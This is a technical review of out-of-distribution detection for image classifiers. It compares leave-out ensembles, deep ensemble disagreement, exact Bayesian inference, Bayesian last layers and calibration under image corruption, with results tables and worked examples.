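In a deep ensemble, disagreement on unfamiliar images is a by-product of random initialization. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using an Ensemble of Self Supervised Leave-out Classifiers* (Vyas, Jammalamadaka and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that instead trains each network to give high-entropy predictions on classes it doesn't learn to classify. The method divides the training classes at random into K groups and trains K networks, each of which treats a different group as stand-in OOD images and learns to classify the rest. With CIFAR-100 and K = 5, each network learns 80 classes and uses the other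 20 as stand-ins. The training loss therefore needs no images from outside the training set.

That loss adds a second term to the usual one:

classification loss + β · max(m + H_ID − H_OOD, 0)

H_ID and H_OOD are the average entropies of the predictions on the learned classes and on the stand-ins, β sets the weight of the new term, and m is a margin, which Vyas and colleagues set to 0.4. If H_ID is 0.2 and H_OOD is 0.5, the new term is 0.1β, and training to reduce it pushes the two averages further apart. If H_ID stays at 0.2 and H_OOD reaches 0.6, the term is zero. Vyas and colleagues found that maximising the difference without a margin led to overfitting. In a test on shrunken scenes from the iSUN dataset, removing the margin lowered the AUROC from 95.7% to 88.3% and the classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 80.0% to 73.0%.

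To score a new image, each network first perturbs it as ODIN does, but in the direction that lowers entropy, and then computes the MSP and the negated entropy at a temperature of 1,000. The final score combines these values across all networks. A familiar image belongs to a class that exactly one network left out, so the other K − 1 should recognise it, while an unfamiliar image should get a low score from all K.

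The table below gives FPR95 for DenseNets. Vyas and colleagues compared their method only with ODIN and argued that it also beats the MSP because ODIN does. The MSP and ODIN figures are those Liang and colleagues published in 2017 for their own networks.

| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN | Leave-out ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.8% | 7.5% | 2.9% |
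| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 3.8% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% | 17.3% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% | 44.3% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% | 0.2% | 38.5% |

The leave-out ensemble clearly does better on photographs but can fail on noise. A Wide ResNet version trained on CIFAR-100 accepted 98.3% of Gaussian noise images and 99.9% of uniform ones, whereas ODIN accepted 1% or less. The networks don't learn to have high entropy on noise, probably because the stand-ins are all photographs of objects.

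The results also vary with the random division of the classes. Over five divisions, the mean FPR95 for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet was 26.6% on shrunken TinyImageNet and 82.2% on Gaussian noise, so the figures in the table come from a favourable division. Vyas and colleagues report that even their worst division gave better results than ODIN on the harder photographs. They did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, or a set of held-out CIFAR-100 classes, where ODIN had barely improved on the MSP.

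Much of the improvement depends on two steps borrowed from ODIN, input perturbation and a high temperature. On iSUN, the complete method had an FPR95 of 23.0%, which rose to 53.5% without the perturbation and 38.6% without the high temperature. Adding entropy to the score made almost no difference once the temperature was high. Larger ensembles did not reliably help either, with an FPR95 of 32.4% for 3 networks, 23.0% for 5, 28.7% for 10 and 23.9% for 20. In a larger ensemble, more networks recognise each familiar image, but each network has fewer stand-in classes.

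The method needs real OOD images for tuning. Vyas and colleagues used iSUN to choose the settings. During training, they also saved the version of each network that best detected a small set of OOD images, as long as its accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the best so far. This procedure is less demanding than ODIN's original one, which tuned the settings separately for each test dataset. But iSUN contains scenes shrunk to the same size as those from LSUN, so the tuning images resembled some of the test images.

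### Whether disagreement identifies unfamiliar images

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested whether disagreement explains the success of deep ensembles. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested them on nine OOD datasets, which included similar ImageNet classes, plants and animals, textures, medical images and noise. They measured disagreement by mutual information, the epistemic part of the predictive entropy.

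They also tested the energy score, which in this report's convention is log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ). It is a smooth version of the maximum logit. For logits of 5, 2 and 1, it gives 5.07. The table shows the mean FPR95 over the nine datasets.

| Score | One network | Five networks |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 66.6% | 63.5% |
| Entropy of the (averaged) prediction | 62.1% | 58.0% |
| Average of the members' entropies | – | 57.5% |
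| Mutual information | – | 78.8% |
| Energy, averaged over the members | 47.7% | 43.4% |

Disagreement between the networks, used alone as a score, did much worse than the entropy of one network. The average of the members' entropies, which ignores disagreement, did slightly better than the full ensemble entropy, which includes it. The choice of score mattered more than the number of networks, since a single network with the energy score beat five networks with entropy by ten points. But on the ImageNet classes most similar to the training classes, five networks still accepted at least 80% of unfamiliar images with every score.

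Members can disagree strongly only if they are individually confident. With K classes, the entropy of the average is at most log K, so the mutual information I obeys

I ≤ log K − average entropy of the members

Suppose an ensemble of five networks classifies images into two classes. For an unfamiliar image, three members give "cat" 60% and two give it 40%, so the mutual information is only 0.02. For a familiar image, four members give "cat" 99% and one gives it 40%, so the mutual information is 0.20. A detector that uses mutual information to measure disagreement would rank the familiar image as far more novel. Total entropy ranks them correctly, at 0.69 for the unfamiliar image and 0.38 for the familiar one.

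The exception was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. Its creators selected unfamiliar images that a trained network classifies with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each ensemble member was confident about these images but that the members chose different classes. Disagreement between members may therefore be most useful for detecting unfamiliar images that a single network classifies confidently.

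They explain the ensemble's advantage differently. Each network is also a detector, with its own errors about which images are familiar, and averaging cancels some of them. If the errors in the members' scores have variance v and a correlation of ρ with each other, the error of the average has variance

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With ρ = 0.8, an ensemble of five networks reduces the variance by 16%, and no number of networks can reduce it by more than 20%. Under this explanation too, shared mistakes limit the benefit of an ensemble. The explanation also implies that researchers should average the best available detection score, as Xia and Bouganis did with energy.

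Disagreement between networks does better in tests on smaller images. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, took 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and used their mutual information to detect SVHN's house numbers. Kirsch then grouped the same networks, averaged the predictions within each group, and measured only the disagreement between groups. Larger groups averaged away more of the disagreement, and the AUROC slowly fell. The drop was modest, but Kirsch notes it was large enough to separate the best methods of the time from simple confidence or entropy. Disagreement between individual networks evidently carried useful information in this test, although house numbers are easier to detect than similar ImageNet classes.

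### Whether one larger network would do as well

Most comparisons set an ensemble against a single one of its members, which has only a fraction of the ensemble's weights. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether the extra capacity explains the benefit. They measured the uncertainty of a prediction as U(p) = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ², which splits in the same way as entropy:

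U(p̄) = average U of the members + variance between the members

If two networks predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), their average uncertainty is 0.18 and the variance of their predictions, summed over both classes, is 0.32. These add up to 0.50, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction.

Abe and colleagues tested whether disagreement between ensemble members helps identify unfamiliar data beyond what their average uncertainty shows, using ten network designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Disagreement was higher on shifted images overall, as earlier work had found. But among images with equal average uncertainty, it was nearly the same on familiar and shifted images, with differences that were a few percentage points at most or not statistically significant. Xia and Bouganis found much the same pattern for images of new classes, except that textures produced slightly more disagreement.

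Abe and colleagues then compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. The two had nearly equal Brier scores, a measure of the squared error of the probabilities, on CIFAR-10 (0.084) and on a newly collected test set of the same classes (0.210). They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new test set. Across many other networks, ensembles performed about as well on shifted images as single networks that matched them on familiar images.

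This experiment did not test whether a larger network matches an ensemble at detecting new classes. The shifted images all belonged to known classes, so a good classifier should recognise them rather than reject them. Xia and Bouganis did use new classes, but they compared the ensemble with one of its members rather than with a larger network.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) give a theoretical reason to expect similar behaviour in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*. They studied a simplified network that has random hidden features, trains only its last layer, and predicts a number rather than a class. It has more features than training examples, so it can fit them exactly. Under mild assumptions, they proved that the average of infinitely many such networks makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide one. The average of M small networks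 also makes predictions close to those of one network with M times as many features.

Because the members' average prediction equals that of the infinitely wide network, the variance between members equals the expected squared difference between a small network's prediction and the infinitely wide network's. It measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity rather than with more data. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, this variance is proportional to a standard Bayesian uncertainty. With ReLU features, the two differed considerably in experiments. Dern and colleagues did not test the detection of unfamiliar images, and real networks also learn their features.

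Kirsch suggests that a wide network already works partly as an ensemble because it averages over many internal units. If so, the members of an ensemble of wide networks would disagree little, like the groups in the CIFAR-10 experiment. In ensembles of ten digit classifiers, disagreement fell as the networks became wider, both on familiar digits and on unfamiliar pictures of clothing. Yet the AUROC for detecting the clothing improved slightly, since the scores still ranked the images well. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who used the same kind of network, found that performance deteriorated markedly on CIFAR-10.

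Kirsch also extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide digit classifier by selecting different subsets of its weights. They disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks, but the entropy of their averaged predictions was worse at detecting out-of-distribution images than the entropy of the original network's predictions.

A more recent objection is that disagreement depends on how engineers train the networks. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, analyses two extreme cases. In one, training leads every member to the same best predictor, so disagreement falls to zero even if the data leave real doubt about the answer. The other is closer to an ordinary deep ensemble, whose members all fit one fixed training set exactly. There the variance between members is

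α² ‖P x‖²

where α is the scale of the random starting weights and P x is the part of the input x that lies in directions the training data leave undetermined. Training doesn't change the weights in those directions, so they keep their random starting values. Doubling α makes the disagreement four times as large, although the data and what they reveal haven't changed.

This matters less for ranking images than for measuring epistemic uncertainty, as with the fixed rate in MC dropout. In Young's formula, α² multiplies every image's variance equally, so it doesn't change the AUROC, while ‖P x‖ is larger for inputs with a large component that the training data don't cover.

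Other recent work also favors separate training over methods that approximate an ensemble with fewer resources. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares deep ensembles with MC dropout and BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights. With ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, deep ensembles were the most accurate and best separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, while BatchEnsemble behaved more like a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg also conclude that separately trained full networks give the strongest uncertainty estimates, but they add that some methods needing only one pass through one network are among the best at OOD detection.

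*Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes one such method. Its single network, trained on CIFAR-10, scored 91.6 out of 100 for detecting house numbers, against 84.8 for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. The scores for detecting CIFAR-100 images were almost equal, at 89.3 and 89.2. The ensemble was slightly better at classifying familiar images and at identifying its own misclassifications.

### The cost of several networks

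An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to train and M times as much memory to store as one network (*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, 2025). MC dropout requires no more of either than a single network. At test time, five ensemble members and five full dropout passes require about the same computation. Ensemble members can train and run in parallel, which saves time if enough hardware is available but doesn't reduce the total computation.

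The leave-out ensemble takes more computation to run because every network perturbs the image as ODIN does, so five networks need ten forward passes and five backward passes per image. Vyas and colleagues recommend three networks where speed is critical, and suggest that the networks in future versions could share most of their weights and branch only near the end. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation, in which a single smaller network learns to reproduce the ensemble's predictions.

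Combining several networks also makes the predicted labels more accurate. In Xia and Bouganis's experiment, an ensemble of five reduced the classification error from 19.0% to 16.3%. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve an existing classifier, since training one large network to perform as well isn't always easy.

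## Exact Bayesian inference and unfamiliar images

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles only approximate a Bayesian average over all plausible weights. When they fail to flag an unfamiliar image, the approximation may be the cause, or exact inference might have failed too. Researchers have tried to distinguish these explanations by studying simplified networks that allow exact inference, and by using enormous amounts of computation on a realistic one.

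### The assumption under test

Bayesian detection assumes that sets of weights with high posterior probability give similar predictions for familiar images and different predictions for unfamiliar ones. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that Bayesian inference does not guarantee this.

Their counterexample has only two hypotheses, g and h, which make different predictions for every possible input. The training data come from g and cover a limited range of inputs. Once the data have shown that g is right, no epistemic uncertainty remains, even for inputs far outside that range.

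Suppose hypothesis g gives "cat" a probability of 90% for every image, hypothesis h gives it 10%, and the two start out equally plausible. After five training images, all labelled "cat", g is 9⁵ = 59,049 times as probable as h. The mutual information between the prediction and the choice of hypothesis falls from 0.368 to about 0.00003. It falls equally for familiar and unfamiliar images, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

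A neural network can represent far more than two functions. The prior over functions determines how much the functions that fit the training images differ on other images, and it follows from the network's architecture and the prior over its weights. Researchers often use OOD tests to compare approximations to the posterior. D'Angelo and Henning object that such a test is a poor measure of an approximation's quality unless the exact posterior is itself a good detector.

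### Exact inference in infinitely wide networks

Exact inference becomes possible if a network's layers are infinitely wide. Each unit sums contributions from every unit in the previous layer. If the weights are random and independent, with variance inversely proportional to the width, this sum is Gaussian by the central limit theorem. The untrained network is then a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

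The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between a function's values at two inputs, and the network's design determines its form. D'Angelo and Henning treat the labels as numbers with Gaussian noise, because the posterior then has an exact formula. Its variance at a new input x* is

v(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*

Here k* lists the kernel values between x* and each training input, and C holds those between all pairs of training inputs, with the noise variance s² added to the diagonal. The first term is the uncertainty before training, and the second is how much the training data reduce it. D'Angelo and Henning use the square root of v as their measure of disagreement. The labels don't appear in the formula, so for a given kernel and noise level the uncertainty depends only on the inputs.

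With a single training input x₁, the formula becomes

v(x*) = k(x*, x*) − k(x*, x₁)² / (k(x₁, x₁) + s²)

A common choice of kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), depends only on the distance between inputs:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly the covariance fades with distance. The variance starts at 1 everywhere. With ℓ = 1 and s² = 0.02, training on one input lowers it to 0.02 at that input, 0.64 at a distance of 1 and 0.9999 at a distance of 3. Each training input reduces uncertainty only in its own neighbourhood. With many inputs, the second term resembles an estimate of the density of the training data, so uncertainty is high wherever data are scarce.

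A ReLU network has a different kernel. For one hidden layer without added constants, it is

k(x, x′) = c ‖x‖ ‖x′‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the two inputs and c is a constant. This kernel responds to direction and length rather than distance. Suppose the training input x₁ has a prior variance of 1. The input 2x₁ points in the same direction but is twice as long, so its prior variance is 4. Its covariance with x₁ is 2, and training reduces its variance to 4 − 4/1.02, or about 0.08. One example has removed 98% of the uncertainty at 2x₁, and it would remove the same share at 100x₁.

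The prior variance also differs across inputs, so some inputs look more uncertain than others even before training. D'Angelo and Henning conclude that the argument for the RBF kernel does not apply to ReLU networks. Other designs come closer to the RBF kernel. For example, a network that uses the cosine function instead of ReLU has a very similar kernel.

### From infinite to finite networks

D'Angelo and Henning illustrated the difference with 20 training points in a plane, drawn from two Gaussian clusters centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2). With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low around the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network, uncertainty did not reflect where the training points were, although the network fitted the training task well.

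They then used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to check whether finite networks behave the same way. HMC draws sets of weights by simulating a particle moving across the posterior, and its samples approach the exact posterior if it runs long enough. They ran five chains of 5,000 steps and kept 1,000 samples. Even at moderate widths, the uncertainty looked much like that of the corresponding infinitely wide network.

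A second dataset consisted of two concentric rings. A good detector should be uncertain in the empty centre and in the gap between the rings. The RBF kernel and a finite network of radial basis functions were uncertain there, but ReLU networks were not.

The prior over weights also mattered. In a one-dimensional test, the same network fitted the data under two different priors, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them. Researchers can design a weight prior to produce a desired prior over functions, but they have to specify the inputs on which it should hold. D'Angelo and Henning compare this to training on OOD examples, because both require anticipating where unfamiliar inputs will lie.

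### What happens with pictures

The two-dimensional plots are a demanding test in one respect, because they show whether uncertainty follows the density of the training data everywhere, while a detector only has to rank the images it receives. But two-dimensional data are far simpler than images. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, an earlier version of the study, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) acknowledge that limited computing power restricted their experiments to low-dimensional problems.

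D'Angelo and Henning later applied exact inference to MNIST. Each model learned from 1,000 images to distinguish two digits, such as 0 and 1. The unfamiliar images showed either the other eight digits or clothing from FashionMNIST. The table gives the mean AUROC over five pairs of digits.

| Kernel | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, ℓ = 1 | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| RBF, ℓ = 5 | 89.2% | 97.9% |
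| RBF, ℓ = 10 | 88.4% | 99.0% |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Cosine, one hidden layer | 88.0% | 99.3% |

The ReLU kernel did as well as the RBF kernel, despite lacking the RBF kernel's theoretical justification. The differences on other digits are also small compared with the standard deviation between pairs, which was about six points for most kernels. Part of the ReLU kernel's success on clothing may come from brightness. Clothing fills more of the picture than a thin pen stroke, which makes ‖x‖ larger and raises the prior variance.

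D'Angelo and Henning attribute the RBF kernel's ordinary results to its pixel-by-pixel measure of distance. By that measure, some clothing pictures were closer to the training digits than some test digits were, so a length scale short enough to reject that clothing also rejects genuine digits. A kernel with a more meaningful measure of image similarity might avoid this.

They also searched for the least uncertain points on flat two-dimensional slices through the space of images. For the ReLU network, these points hardly looked like digits. They suggest this search as a general check on detectors, because any chosen set of OOD datasets can cover only a tiny part of the space of unfamiliar images. The check reveals a weakness that the AUROC of 99.5% does not show, but the strange points it finds may never occur in use.

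Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) report more favourable results for infinitely wide networks in *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*. They used these networks to classify CIFAR-10 photographs, with a softmax and samples from the posterior. On SVHN's house numbers, the infinitely wide convolutional network had a mean confidence of 46%, compared with 72% for an ordinary finite one. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 47% and 81%.

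Adlam and colleagues report no AUROC, but their other figures limit how much mean confidence could differ between familiar images (CIFAR-10) and unfamiliar ones (CIFAR-100). Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the calibration error, which averages the gap between the two over groups of images with similar confidence. The finite network had an accuracy of 57.6% and a calibration error of 28.3 points, so its mean confidence on CIFAR-10 was at most 85.9%, less than five points above its mean confidence on CIFAR-100. The infinite network had an accuracy of 60.9% and a calibration error of 3.1 points, so its mean confidence on CIFAR-10 was at least 57.8%, which is at least ten points above its mean confidence on CIFAR-100.

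Adlam and colleagues attribute part of the finite network's overconfidence to training a single set of weights rather than to the prior, while D'Angelo and Henning attribute more of it to the prior. These explanations are compatible because averaging over the posterior can improve on a single set of weights even if the resulting uncertainty doesn't reflect where the training data lie. Adlam and colleagues measured the confidence of the averaged prediction, which includes aleatoric uncertainty, whereas D'Angelo and Henning measured only disagreement.

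### Whether generalising well conflicts with staying uncertain

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that a prior that improves predictions can make detection worse. They fitted 35 noisy points from a sine wave with an RBF kernel, which assumes only that the function is smooth, and with a periodic kernel, which assumes that it repeats. The periodic kernel had a lower mean squared error on test points (0.014 against 0.029) and explained the training data better. But it was confident far beyond the training range, so its uncertainty did not show where the training data were.

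The general argument is that predicting well from limited data requires a prior that rules out most functions, while high uncertainty away from that data requires a prior that allows many. A standard bound on prediction error supports the first claim, because it grows with the distance between the posterior and the prior. If a narrow prior already favours the right functions, the posterior can stay close to it and the bound is lower.

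The example shows only that a conflict can arise, which is all D'Angelo and Henning claim. Whether the conflict is a problem depends on the unfamiliar input. If the sine wave continues outside the training range, confidence there is justified, just as an image classifier should still recognise a dog in a slightly darker photograph. A picture of a new class has no correct label among the known ones, so confidence in any of them is always a mistake. A prior for image classifiers would have to support confident predictions for the darker photograph but not for the new class.

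### A Bayesian last layer

Hein and colleagues proved that scaling up an image pushes an ordinary ReLU network's confidence towards 100%. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) prove that, with two classes, a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps the confidence below a fixed limit as the image is scaled up, even if the distribution covers only the last layer's weights.

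Let φ be the features that enter the last layer, μ the mean of its weights and Σ their covariance. The averaged confidence is approximately 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), where

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

An ordinary network has only the top of this fraction. Far from the data, the features grow in proportion to the factor α that multiplies the image. The top then grows in proportion to α, but so does the bottom, and z levels off. In the limit,

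|z| ≤ ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ)

where λ is the variance of the weights in the direction in which they vary least. With ‖μ‖ = 2 and λ = 1, the confidence can't exceed 96%. With λ = 4, the limit is 83%.

As in MC dropout, each sampled network becomes certain far from the data, and the averaged prediction is less confident only because the samples disagree. The proof holds for any Gaussian distribution with positive variance in every direction, whether or not it resembles the posterior, so it does not show that the benefit comes from accurate Bayesian inference.

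Kristiadi and colleagues used a Laplace approximation, which needs no retraining. It centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and takes its covariance from the curvature of the loss around them. They chose the prior variance so that confidence was high on familiar images and low on random noise.

The table gives the AUROC for an ordinary network, one with a Bayesian last layer, and one with a Laplace approximation over all layers. The noise images have pixel values multiplied by 2,000. EMNIST contains handwritten characters.

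| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary | Last layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | EMNIST | 89.2% | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| MNIST | scaled noise | 0.1% | 9.6% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 91.9% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | scaled noise | 10.9% | 100.0% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.8% | 80.4% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | scaled noise | 2.8% | 99.9% | 84.2% |

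The gains on scaled noise are very large, but these inputs are not valid images, and the tuning also used noise. On real images, the Bayesian last layer added between about half a point and three points. Like dropout in the last layer, it can't help with feature overlap. A confidence limit below 100% can also be too high to help. With the Bayesian last layer, the MNIST classifier's mean confidence on scaled noise was still 99.9%.

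The last-layer method takes little compute, though. It made predictions for the CIFAR-10 test set in 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for the ordinary network and 151 seconds for the version that covers all layers.

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) addresses the remaining overconfidence. The variance of a finite Bayesian ReLU network grows with α², so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean logit. Kristiadi and colleagues add a Gaussian process that represents infinitely many extra ReLU units and whose variance grows with α³. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation then shrinks as 1/√α, and confidence falls towards 1/K for any number of classes K.

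This addition has little effect close to the training data, so they also applied it to the outputs of the hidden layers. A CIFAR-10 classifier's FPR95, averaged over five OOD datasets, was 38.9% for the ordinary network, 29.8% with a Bayesian last layer and 24.2% with the extension. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 72.2%, 69.5% and 63.0%. Without noise images for tuning, the extension only reduced the CIFAR-10 figure to 29.6%.

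These theorems are compatible with D'Angelo and Henning's argument. Kristiadi and colleagues prove what happens as inputs move infinitely far from the training data, whereas D'Angelo and Henning address the gaps between and around the training data. A network can be suitably uncertain far from the data and still be confident in the centre of a ring of training points. The extension also supports the view that the prior matters, because it works by changing which functions are possible under the model.

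### Sampling the posterior of an image classifier

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues came closest to exact inference on a realistic image classifier. They ran HMC for a 20-layer residual network on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, using 512 of Google's specialised processors. Each sample took 70,248 small steps, and every step used the whole training set. The 720 samples they kept took as much computation as more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

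The detection score was the maximum softmax probability of the averaged prediction. The comparison included an ensemble of 50 networks, ODIN, and the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features are from those typical of each class.

| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 85.7% | 88.1% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| ODIN | 85.8% | 96.7% |
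| Mahalanobis | 88.2% | 99.1% |

HMC beat the ensemble by 0.4 points on the near-OOD images of CIFAR-100 and by 2.9 points on the house numbers of SVHN. ODIN, which needs only one network, matched HMC on CIFAR-100 and did far better on SVHN. These results are the most direct evidence that poor approximation of the posterior is not the main obstacle. If it were, HMC should have improved more on the ensemble, since it approximates the posterior much more closely.

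No one can prove that HMC has fully explored such a posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared separate chains and found that about 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images passed a standard check for agreement, although some individual weights clearly did not. One chain gave the same top class as the average of the other two on 94.0% of CIFAR-10 test images. Deep ensembles agreed with HMC on 91.5%, and a common form of variational inference agreed on 88.8%. The approximations therefore differ from the posterior, but getting closer to it improved detection little.

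Izmailov and colleagues also had to replace the ReLU used in ordinary image classifiers with a smoother function and leave out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images. Their result is therefore not direct evidence about the posterior of a ReLU network.

Izmailov and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration on familiar data changed little over a wide range of prior variances. This does not contradict D'Angelo and Henning's emphasis on the prior. They accept that many priors generalise well and claim only that these priors can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov and colleagues also saw a sign of such a difference. HMC was more accurate than the ensemble on ordinary CIFAR-10 images (89.6% against 88.5%) but less accurate on corrupted ones (70.9% against 77.0%).

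Izmailov and colleagues call the detection results good, while D'Angelo and Henning say that Bayesian networks are often only marginally better at detection than networks without epistemic uncertainty. The results in the table fit D'Angelo and Henning's description better, at least for this network and prior.

### Small training sets

Bayesian methods should help more when data are scarce, because many different sets of weights then remain plausible. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with 500 to 5,000 training images. They approximated the posterior with a separate Gaussian for each weight and averaged 500 sampled networks.

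The table gives the AUROC for the entropy of a single ordinary network, and for the total entropy and mutual information of the Bayesian one.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Ordinary entropy | Bayesian entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from MNIST | FashionMNIST | 52.4% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| 1,000 from MNIST | FashionMNIST | 68.0% | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| 5,000 from MNIST | FashionMNIST | 79.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
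| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 82.7% | 83.4% | 78.4% |
| 5,000 from CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 90.8% | 91.1% | 79.0% |

On MNIST, the Bayesian network had a large advantage over the ordinary network, especially with 500 training images. But it also classified more accurately at that size (92.6% against 84.2%), so some of the gain may come from less overfitting rather than from a better measure of epistemic uncertainty. The ordinary network was a weak baseline, too. With 500 images, its entropy had an AUROC of only 14.5% against Omniglot's handwritten characters, far worse than guessing. Raina and Schmah did not include an ensemble or MC dropout, either of which might have reduced the difference.

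On CIFAR-10, both networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, and the Bayesian one used those weights as the centre of its prior. The Bayesian network's advantage nearly disappeared for entropy. It was somewhat larger for the maximum logit, whose mean AUROC over four OOD datasets rose from 90.7% to 92.6% when Raina and Schmah averaged the logits over the sampled networks. Mutual information did badly, with a mean AUROC of 68.7%. Raina and Schmah suspect that their simple Gaussian prior is responsible, but the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments also differed in the images, the network and the use of pretrained weights.

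The MNIST results are compatible with the two-hypothesis example, in which uncertainty disappears because the data determine which hypothesis is correct. With only 500 images, much uncertainty remains. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) bases a general objection on the reverse case, in which epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detection as the training set grows. How much this uncertainty shrinks on unfamiliar images again depends on the prior. With an RBF kernel of fixed length scale, even unlimited data from the same source would barely reduce the uncertainty far from those data.

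## Tests on corrupted images and on catching classification errors

Most of the tests described so far measured whether a detector can separate known classes from new ones. A classifier can also fail on a class it was trained on, for example when blur hides the object. As the blur gets worse and accuracy falls, the classifier's confidence should fall too. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this happens, comparing softmax confidence with Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout), ensembles and Bayesian networks. It left out ODIN and other methods designed for OOD detection, partly because some of them rely on examples of OOD data.

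### Calibration error

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort the test images into groups by their maximum softmax probability (MSP) and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

ECE = Σₛ (nₛ/N) · |aₛ − cₛ|

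Here nₛ is the number of images in group s, N is the total number, aₛ is the group's accuracy and cₛ is its average confidence. Suppose a classifier has an average confidence of 95% on 60 images and gets 54 of them right (90%). On another 40 images, its average confidence is 70% and it gets 20 right (50%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percentage points.

A classifier with a low ECE can still be a poor detector. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives each class 10% for every image has an ECE of zero, but its confidence can't distinguish one image from another. Squaring every confidence value changes the ECE but not the AUROC, because the ranking stays the same. The ECE also requires correct labels, so researchers can't compute it for images of new classes.

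### The 2019 comparison

Ovadia and colleagues tested ordinary softmax confidence, MC dropout and ensembles of ten networks. They also tested temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a number chosen to improve the probabilities on clean held-out images, and variational Bayesian networks, which learn a separate Gaussian distribution for each weight. In other versions, they applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

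The MNIST tests used digits rotated or shifted sideways by increasing amounts. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests used 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of intensity, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. For fully unfamiliar images, the MNIST tests used the printed letters of notMNIST, and the CIFAR-10 tests used the house numbers of SVHN.

The table gives the ECE over the corrupted test sets, in percentage points. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of these sets exceeded.

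| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| MC dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| MC dropout, last layer only | 13.6 | 29.2 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Variational network | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

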